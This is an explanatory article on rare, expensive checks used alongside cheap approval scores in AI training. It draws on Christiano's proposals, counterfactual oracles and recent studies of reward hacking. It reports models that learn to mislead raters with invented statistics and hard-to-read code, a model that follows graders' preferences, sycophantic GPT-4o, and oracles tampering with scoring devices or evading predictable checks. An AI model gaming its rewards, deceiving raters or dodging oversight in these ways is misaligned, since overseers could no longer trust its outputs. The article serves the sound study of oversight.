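# Rare expensive checks for telling approval from correctness in AI training

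## What problem are rare expensive checks meant to solve?

Rare expensive checks are a proposed safeguard in the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers score almost all of a system's outputs with a cheap method, such as a quick human rating, and verify a small fraction with a much more expensive and more accurate one. The verified outputs let training reward a right answer more than one that merely looks right, which the cheap scores do not do. Paul Christiano, a researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, described the approach in May 2016, some years before chatbots made training on human approval routine.

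### Training by reward

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually go through a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust it to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into outputs. An episode is one task the policy attempts, together with its output and any reward that follows.

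Developers would like to reward correctness, meaning that the output does what they really wanted, regardless of who approves of it. Checking this for every episode is usually too expensive, since a specialist may need hours to decide whether a single legal memo is sound. So developers use an approval proxy, a cheap score for every output that stands in for correctness. The proxy can be a quick human rating, a simple automatic test, or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. An accepted error is a wrong output that the proxy accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls this a "hack", as do several other papers. The word suggests cunning, but the paper's definition also covers innocent mistakes that the rater misses.

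OpenAI has described a case in which cheap signals agreed with one another but were misleading. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. Before the release, the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the use of clicks, and its testers had not identified the fault as sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). Still, the only warning came from slow and expensive human judgement. Test users' clicks were unlikely to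 reveal the problem, because they were the same sort of signal that the training had just rewarded.

### When approval and correctness earn the same reward

One policy might give whatever answer is correct, while another gives whatever answer the rater is most likely to approve. If the rater approves the correct answer and nothing else on every training prompt, both policies earn full marks, and training does not favor either. Which one emerges depends on other influences, such as habits from earlier training or how easily a network can represent each rule. In the formal model of Moya and colleagues, expected reward depends only on the probability of acceptance, so correct responses and accepted errors count equally.

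In a well-known toy case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to introduce a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study concerns policies that act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. Such a policy can look identical to a well-intentioned one while the grader watches, so the researchers altered the beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measured how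 far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late versions, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a further test, the late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. This evidence comes from a single training run and a model without safety training, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show that the policy that pleases the grader can arise in real training.

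*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to strengthen, points out that if disobeying instructions can earn more reward than following them, training pushes against the motives the developers intended. A policy that pursues approval and one that pursues correctness earn the same reward on prompts where approval and correctness coincide, but the first earns more on prompts where they differ and only the cheap rater scores the answer.

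This is why more varied prompts do not solve the problem by themselves. Variety does work in some settings. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves, so training provides no signal against the corner rule. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere in about a tenth of the mazes, ordinary training produced mice that went for the cheese. But the reward followed the cheese wherever it was. The researchers list among their assumptions that training has a reliable reward for the true goal in the mazes that distinguish the two goals.

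With a cheap rater, that assumption fails where it matters, on questions where the persuasive answer differs from the right one. Developers can add thousands of unusual questions of this kind, but if the same hurried person scores them all, the persuasive answer will be rewarded. Extra variety still helps on questions the rater can judge well, but on the others it trains the policy to be more persuasive.

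### What a check adds

A check is an expensive verification of one output; Moya and colleagues, among others, call it an audit. It can take three forms:

- In expert review, someone with more knowledge and more time examines the output, as when an accountant works line by line through a tax return that its owner found convincing.
- With a delayed outcome, the checker waits for events that will happen anyway. A forecast promises a dry Saturday, and on Saturday it either rains or does not.
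- For a real-world result, someone acts on the output and observes what follows. A cook tries out a new recipe and tastes the dish.

Experts also make mistakes. To study the limits of supervision, researchers run sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts grade the result.

The check rate is the fraction of outputs that are checked. Most checks confirm the rating. A separating episode is a checked episode in which approval and correctness disagree. These episodes are valuable because they can be used in training to distinguish approval from correctness.

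In a made-up example, raters approve 90,000 of a policy's 100,000 answers and reject the other 10,000. Of the approved answers, 3,600 are wrong, and 2,000 of the rejected ones are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 86,400 | 3,600 | 90,000 |
| Raters reject | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 88,400 | 11,600 | 100,000 |

The raters judge 94.4% of the answers correctly, which would be respectable for quick work. But 4% of the answers they approve are wrong, and training reinforces these 3,600 answers while discouraging 2,000 good ones that the raters rejected. The developers can't see these errors from the ratings, which show only the totals in the last column, 90,000 approved and 10,000 rejected.

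Now the developers check 1,000 of the answers, or 1%, at random. About 900 of these were approved, and the checks should find about 36 accepted errors among them. The other 100 or so were rejected, and about 20 of those should turn out to be right. This gives about 56 separating episodes, and the raters were right in the other 944 cases. The developers run nearly 28 checks for each accepted error they find, and about 3,564 accepted errors go unnoticed.

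A 1% check is therefore almost useless as a filter. Its value has to come from what the policy learns from the 36 errors and from what we can infer from them about the rest, given that the selection was random.

Checks change which outputs earn reward, but however often they are run, they don't determine why the policy produces those outputs. Højmark and colleagues note that even a model trained with a perfect grader could go wrong when its outputs aren't graded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motives, makes the related point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

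### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Christiano named the idea semi-supervised reinforcement learning in a May 2016 essay. The learner sees its true reward only in labelled episodes. It observes everything else in unlabelled episodes too, and its performance counts in both kinds. Labels may be assigned at random, with a fixed probability for each episode, or the learner may request them where it expects to learn the most.

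Christiano's example was a reward button that a user presses whenever the system has done a task well. In ordinary reinforcement learning the press is the reward, so anything that produces a press is a success, including tricking the user. He proposed instead to let a careful evaluation determine the true reward in a few episodes and to treat the button as evidence about that reward in all the others. Presses normally indicate good work, but they stop doing so if the system obtains them by trickery, so a learner that aims for the true reward gains nothing from them.

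The argument depends on the learner using approval as evidence of correctness. Suppose instead that developers keep using the approval score as the reward and override it only in the episodes they check. If they check 1% of episodes, an error that wins approval would still earn 99% as much reward on average as a correct answer. Such rare checks would do little to discourage these errors unless they also changed how training treats unchecked episodes.

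Christiano also proposed measuring cost as N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F the number of labels, so one label costs as much as 1,000 episodes. For the 100,000 answers above, 1,000 checks bring the total to 1.1 million units, 1 million of them for the checks. Checking every answer would cost 100.1 million, about 91 times as much. At a check rate of 0.1%, the checks would cost the same as the episodes, but 100 random checks should find only three or four accepted errors. The factor of 1,000 is a convention, and a real check may be far cheaper or far more expensive. Still, the measure shows that a method can learn quickly and be too expensive because of the labels it uses.

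Developers also cannot buy the labels once and store them. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained why, using the example of a question-answering system. People can write a bank of model answers and reuse it for every new system, but this trains each system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better by answering differently. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this problem, but the scores apply only to that system, and it needs new ones as its answers change during training. If a policy starts making a new kind of error that gets accepted, checks of its earlier answers will not reveal it.

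The other early statement came a month later, in June 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote. The paper has a section on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when the true objective is too expensive to evaluate often, and credits his essay in a footnote. In its example, the true objective for an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time for that in every training episode. It is quicker to check whether the user seems happy on seeing the room, or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper suggests combining limited evaluations of the true objective with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. From a very small number of detailed inspections, the robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good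 guide to the true reward, and later that checking for visible dirt is an even quicker guide.

Amodei and colleagues also thought that the arrangement would discourage concealment. Hiding a mess under the rug breaks the connection between the user's reaction and the real reward, so a robot trained this way would avoid it. This holds only if the detailed inspection includes a look under the rug. They acknowledge this condition by describing the true approval metric as sparse but reliable. They reported no results but proposed experiments, beginning with simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. The experiments would test whether a system that is shown its reward in a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as fast as one that is shown it every time.

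*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, provided evidence the next year that sparse feedback can be enough. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The researchers could measure this because those tasks have a built-in score, which they withheld from the agent. A stronger score that an experiment treats as the truth is called a gold reward, and in other experiments it may itself be a model's judgement.

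These comparisons were rare, but they were not checks in the sense used here, because the raters' preferences defined the goal and no more careful or expert judgement was used to correct their mistakes. The raters were contractors without special expertise who typically took three to five seconds per choice. The experiment showed that a learner can learn a lot from a little feedback on tasks where an untrained person can see whether a robot is doing well.

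*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later applied the semi-supervised scheme to language models that solve mathematics problems. Instead of using a rater, the model answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as right. When the majority is wrong, training makes the model more confident in the error, and the next majority is larger. To interrupt this loop, the researchers supplied true answers for some questions. Simply adding 3,000 unlabelled questions, with a related signal based on the model's confidence, to 1,000 labelled ones improved accuracy by only 0.6%. Results improved when the researchers used the labelled questions to decide which unlabelled ones to trust, keeping those on which the model's apparent success rate rose and fell as it did on the labelled set. With this method, a model trained on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions outperformed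 one trained on 45,000 labelled questions. The labels came from an answer key, though, and the errors to be corrected were the model's own habits. A policy that has learned to satisfy a human rater is a harder case, because its errors are the ones the rater is least likely to notice.

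## Why can cheap feedback not reveal its own errors?

### Evidence from human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters notice and mark down a policy that begins to win approval with wrong answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a policy with a reward that imitates people's ratings.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes every test, an average of 34 per problem. Training did not use the correct answers or the full sets of tests. For the reading questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgements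 of similar arguments or on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming problems, the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

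| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The third column gives the raters' false-positive rate on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers cannot explain the increase. The raters had not become careless either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs. But the trained model invented statistics that the raters found authoritative and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. Its faulty programs were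 harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on the true reward, which was given only for correct outputs. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it did with the proxy. A developer who could see only the approval figures would have preferred the proxy-trained models.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and reran one of its three set-ups for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site. They found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models never received the passages. The policy therefore had little chance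 to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score answers only on how their arguments sounded.

In their rerun with the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and the cuts in the programming task were milder, affecting about a third of the problems.

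*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that such cuts are common outside the largest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. They stand by their model as an illustration of unintended deception. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, where a policy can often win approval by answering correctly. It is more informative about questions where the policy does not know the answer and the reward does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

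Raters may not learn from experience which systems to distrust unless they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, which Jones and colleagues count as equally persuasive. They deliberately chose hard questions, on which students in a preliminary test scored 47% with two options to choose from. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their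 own with which to catch the errors, as is also true of raters when a policy knows more than they do.

### How accepted errors grow

More skilled raters would catch more errors. Moya and colleagues consider the more general problem of what anyone could learn about correctness from approval scores alone. They divide a policy's outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. The approval proxy, which they call the verifier, gives a reward of 1 to every output it accepts and 0 to the rest. They assume it accepts all correct outputs.

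Let C be the probability that the policy produces a correct output, and E the probability that it produces an incorrect output that is accepted. The expected reward is the probability of acceptance, P = C + E, so a policy with C = 60% and E = 10% has the same expected reward as one with C = 10% and E = 60%.

Let q = E/P be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so C = P(1 − q). Training pushes the acceptance rate P up, but q can rise or fall. If P rises from 70% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 50%, correctness C falls from 56% to 45%. In general, C falls whenever P times the rate of change of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of change of P.

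Whether q grows depends on how the three kinds of output are related inside the policy. A policy has a single set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, so a change that makes one output more likely also affects others. For each group there is a direction in which to adjust the parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions c for correct outputs, e for accepted errors and r for rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues model training as a continuous climb towards higher reward, and apart from a positive factor the policy moves in the direction

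(c − r) + q(e − c).

The first part leads away from rejected outputs and towards correct ones. The second part turns the policy towards accepted errors, in proportion to their share, because they earn reward too. The share of errors grows if this movement helps accepted errors more than correct outputs, which is the case when

(e − c) · (c − r) + q|e − c|² > 0.

The paper calls the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so the more common errors already are, the more this term adds to their growth. The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if learning the traits that distinguish correct outputs from rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose rejected legal memos are clumsy, correct ones are fluent, and accepted but wrong ones are the most fluent. Training that teaches fluency then favours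 the wrong memos most. Leakage can also be negative. If correct memos cite the most precedents and rejected ones the fewest, learning to cite precedents favours correct memos over accepted errors.

In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues set the initial leakage to −1 and |e − c|² to 4, so the share of errors should grow at first if 4q − 1 is positive, which means q exceeds 25%. They tried starting shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, each with an initial acceptance rate of two-thirds. Acceptance rose in all three cases. Correctness also improved when the share started at 10%, but it improved for a while and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. The condition describes one moment in training, and the directions can change as the policy does, so even developers who knew the starting share could not calculate the final outcome from it.

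Experiments with language models also suggest that a proxy's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They altered an accurate proxy so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and their accuracy improved but levelled off too low. When the word was "python", they learned to write something resembling computer code, followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the proxy accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Random errors at moderate rates mostly slowed learning, since a model cannot learn to trigger an error that has no pattern.

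### Two truths and one training record

A proxy reward can look healthy while the true reward falls. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by building a task in which a program computes the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the request that mattered. One proxy tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained on it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

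A developer without the exact reward might hope to find some trace of the problem elsewhere in the training data. Moya and colleagues allow for a very complete record, with every prompt, output and proxy score, and the policy's parameters and gradients at each step. They prove three limits on what anyone can guarantee from it:

- Detection: no monitor can reliably tell whether there are any accepted errors.
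- Identification: even if someone knows that there are errors, no monitor can guarantee the right label for any given accepted output.
- Selective control: no method can guarantee that accepted errors become less likely without correct outputs becoming less likely too.

The proofs compare worlds that differ only in what is true. Suppose a policy answers a tax question with either "deductible" or "not deductible", and the rater accepts both answers. In one world the first answer is right, and in the other the second is. Training starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices in both worlds. Nothing in training depends on the tax code, so in both worlds the policy sees the same prompt and gives the same answer, and the rater accepts it. The training program then makes the same update, so the next step also begins from identical policies. By induction, the two training records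 remain identical however long training continues.

The other results follow from this. The detection result compares a world in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. The records are the same in both, so an alarm goes off equally often, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The identification result compares two worlds that give every accepted output opposite labels. Any prediction about an output is right in exactly one of them, so in at least one world the monitor errs with a probability of 50% or more.

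Control fails for the same reason. An adjustment that makes "deductible" less likely and "not deductible" more likely removes errors in one world and correct answers in the other. The method receives the same record in both worlds, so it has to make the same adjustment in both. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, does not solve this problem. The penalty limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but it does not determine whether that probability rises or falls. If the original policy already tends to give the wrong answer, the penalty can undo an improvement.

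These worst-case results count every possible labelling of the accepted outputs as a candidate for the truth, however implausible. For a page of sums, someone who can do arithmetic will reject most of the candidates. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may do well on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the pairs of worlds on which the proofs depend. But that knowledge is information about correctness from outside the approval scores. Developers cannot get it by collecting more scores from the same proxy, and the proofs do not specify where else they could get it.

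### What one check adds

A check rules out every possibility that disagrees with its result. In the tax example, a single check separates the two worlds. With ten accepted outputs and no other knowledge, there are 1,024 possible sets of labels, and one check leaves 512. The nine unchecked outputs are still as uncertain as before, because a check can help with them only if something connects them to the checked one.

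Moya and colleagues use the connection inside the policy, where similar outputs depend on the same parameters. Their method, projected audit correction, modifies each step of ordinary training on the proxy:

1. Check some of the accepted outputs and note which are wrong.
2. Find the direction in the parameters that would make these errors less likely.
3. Remove the part of that direction that would change the overall probability of acceptance. This is the projection.
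4. Add what remains to the ordinary update.

The third step is there because errors and correct outputs often have a lot in common, so an update that suppresses a fluent wrong memo may also suppress fluent correct ones. After the projection, the correction by itself does not change P at that moment. Since P = C + E, any probability it removes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

The paper also gives a bound on the share of errors over time:

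q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−kt) + (D/4k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

Here k measures the strength of the correction, and D is an upper limit on how strongly the proxy's reward pushes the policy towards errors. The initial share decays exponentially, but as long as this pressure lasts, the bound allows a remainder of up to D/4k. The guarantee holds only if the checks cover every accepted error the policy could produce and the correction never falls below a minimum strength.

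An experiment tested the method under less ideal conditions, with estimated gradients and ordinary training steps. The policy was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt contained six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the correct answer had twelve digits, but the proxy checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a twelve-digit hint with the last two digits correct and at least one mistake in the first ten. Copying the hint was therefore an easy way to produce a wrong answer that the proxy would accept.

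The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the proxy would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Each run generated 320 outputs. The table shows averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
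|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No checks | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted outputs checked | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half checked | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter checked | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The run without checks did as well on acceptance as any other, although the policy got almost everything wrong. Checking a quarter of the accepted outputs took 72 checks per run on average, compared with 292.6 for checking them all, and kept about 97% of the gain in correctness. Checking half did slightly worse than checking a quarter, probably by chance, as the results varied by several points between runs.

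The projection mattered less than the checks. A simpler version, which subtracts the direction of the checked errors without projecting it, reached 98.4% correctness when every accepted output was checked and 96.1% when a quarter were. But projection made correctness improve sooner. After five rounds with all accepted outputs checked, correctness was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. The simpler version also temporarily lowered acceptance in most runs.

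This was a favourable setting for checks. Checking a quarter of accepted outputs meant checking about 22% of all outputs, which is not rare. More than half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, so the checks found errors immediately. If only 4% of accepted outputs were wrong, as in the made-up example of 100,000 answers, 72 checks would find about three errors. Every prompt also offered the same obvious way to cheat, so what the policy learned from one copied hint applied to all the others. If a policy misled its raters in many unrelated ways, each way would need its own checks, unless the errors shared some habit that training could suppress.

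### How far the assumptions hold

Moya and colleagues assume that the proxy stays the same throughout training. Developers often retrain their reward models or add new tests, so an error that was once accepted can later be rejected even if the policy hasn't changed. The growth equations don't cover such changes. The argument from identical records seems more robust. If a new reward model comes only from more ratings by the same sort of rater, those ratings will be the same in both worlds, and so will the new model.

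A fixed proxy's error rate can rise during training, because the policy can move towards outputs that the proxy misjudges. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the proxy accepted wrong answers close to the right number. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. An error rate measured before training can therefore become badly out of date.

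Another assumption is that the proxy never rejects a correct output. Human raters do, for instance when the truth is unwelcome or badly explained. Without this assumption, the ratings still can't reveal their own errors, since pairs of indistinguishable worlds are still possible. But the correction then guarantees less, because total correctness includes correct outputs that the proxy rejects, and these can decline faster than accepted correct outputs increase. The method would miss this loss because it checks only accepted outputs.

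How much this matters in practice is less clear. Egashira and colleagues made their proxy reject correct answers written in a particular format. The models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with an accurate proxy. Those models could give the same answer in another format, but if raters reject the content of a correct answer, rewording it may not help. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances.

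The labels from the checks must also be right. In the digit task, a program supplied them without error, but an expert's systematic mistakes would push the policy in the wrong direction. A second look by someone with the same knowledge and the same few minutes as the raters is another cheap rating. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be misled in the same way as the raters.

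The strongest assumption is that checks cover all the accepted errors. Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the direction that suppresses the checked errors also suppresses accepted errors as a whole. In the digit task, every accepted output was equally likely to be checked, and a new selection was drawn each time. When the researchers instead checked a small, fixed set of outputs in their simulations, many accepted errors remained. Even if a direction suppresses accepted errors at first, its effect can weaken or reverse as the policy changes.

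Developers can also look for gaps before training begins by comparing the proxy with the truth on prepared examples. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their faulty proxies ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The proxy that ignored padding did so about 21% of the time. Together with a short trial run, these comparisons predicted what kind of trouble training would bring, including which faults would do no harm, but they did not reliably predict how much damage there would be. The results also depended on the choice of examples. Without the padded explanations the researchers had included, the proxy that ignored padding would have looked better than it was.

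## What does checking at random guarantee, and how does it correct the cheap scores?

Moya and colleagues used similarities inside the policy to connect checked outputs with unchecked ones. Random selection also connects them, and it requires no theory of how the policy works. If chance alone decides which outputs are checked, the checked ones are a fair sample of all outputs.

### Counterfactual oversight

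Christiano based a method of supervision on this fact, which he called counterfactual oversight. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagined an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person, who may take hours to reply. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. At this rate people review one decision in 100,000, so they can spend much longer on each review than if they had to approve every decision.

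Christiano gave two reasons for not lowering the rate of checks to zero. First, someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job, although one person can stay in practice by overseeing thousands of machines. Second, the system needs real answers to learn from. A weak system may have to ask regularly, but a capable one may need very few answers, since anyone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can guess what the speaker would think of a plan to drop them.

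Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* restates the proposal in terms of ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect and label examples, train a system on them, and then deploy it. The deployed system may meet new kinds of input, or rely on coincidences that held only in the examples. Christiano proposes instead to label a random subset of the decisions the system makes in use and to keep training on them. Because the random choice comes after the decision, any decision may become a training example.

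Suppose every output has a 1% chance of a check, whatever the prompt and whatever the policy wrote, and the policy can't predict the draw. Then

P(wrong | checked) = P(wrong | not checked).

The policy has no information about which outputs will be checked, so it cannot behave well only on those. The same equation holds if "wrong" is replaced by any other property of an output, including properties nobody has thought to look for. If 2% of the policy's answers contain an invented court case, about 2% of the checked answers will too. Good behaviour on the checked outputs is therefore evidence of equally good behaviour on the unchecked ones, and the only source of error is chance in which outputs are selected.

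Both conditions matter. If a company checks only weekday answers, a policy that can tell the date could learn to be careful on weekdays and persuasive at weekends. If the company chooses in advance which prompts to check, the policy may learn some feature that distinguishes them. An ordinary random number generator will normally be good enough, and Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure one.

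The equation applies to the policy's original outputs. After developers train the policy on the checked answers, it may do better on those prompts than on others, so a second test on the same prompts could give too high a score.

### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, arrived at the same structure from a different problem. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It could still affect the world by manipulating the people who read its answers, so they wanted a reward that would give it no incentive to manipulate them.

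In their design, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value to emerge and scores the answer against it. When there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and its episode ends, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the value it actually expects. Minus the squared error is an example.

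Charming or frightening the reader doesn't increase this reward, because nobody reads the answers that count toward it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram, there is no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world doesn't affect the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of the fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did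 not, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw them.

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would instead have settled on 10.5 for the same company, because a public prediction of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5. That forecast is perfectly accurate and also creates most of the difference it reports. The counterfactual oracle avoids such self-fulfilling answers, but its forecasts are wrong about what happens when people read them.

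In the experiment, the coin toss ensures that the oracle's answers follow the same distribution with and without an erasure. It does not ensure this for the outcomes, because an erasure changes what happens next. Developers who check a policy's forecasts or advice therefore need to know whether the check itself alters the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the question must still be answerable after an erasure. If the oracle predicts whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even though nobody has read the prediction. The developers also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second.

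Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this is the same idea as Christiano's, because an erasure selects the episode for training. Dai named three ingredients: labels that the oracle's answer cannot influence, learning that never stops, and random selection.

In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is a physical device, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, would not favour tampering. Dai noted that a difficulty remained, because one model might minimise the real distance between its answer and the truth, while another might minimise the number that the scoring system outputs. The two models behave identically in every episode without tampering, so a random draw of such episodes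 can't distinguish them. Approval and correctness pose the same problem when they always go together, but here the problem affects the check itself.

### Why the guarantee covers only averages

Suppose developers check 1,000 of 100,000 outputs at random and find nothing harmful. They can be about 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the outputs are harmful, because if 0.3% were, the checks would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. But that still allows for almost 300 harmful outputs. If just one output were disastrous, the checks would have had a 1% chance of including it, and even then the check might have come after the disaster.

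Christiano calls the situations in which this is acceptable low-stakes, meaning that any small number of decisions matters very little, so developers care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain. A chatbot that recommends recipes is nearly low-stakes. It may give bad advice for a week after its users' habits change, but the checks will reveal the problem and training will correct it. A system with permission to delete a hospital's records is far from low-stakes, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

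He also gives the idea a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before training can respond to any given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Because of the square root, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. With 100 times as many decisions, it is a tenth as large. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple learning problems whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

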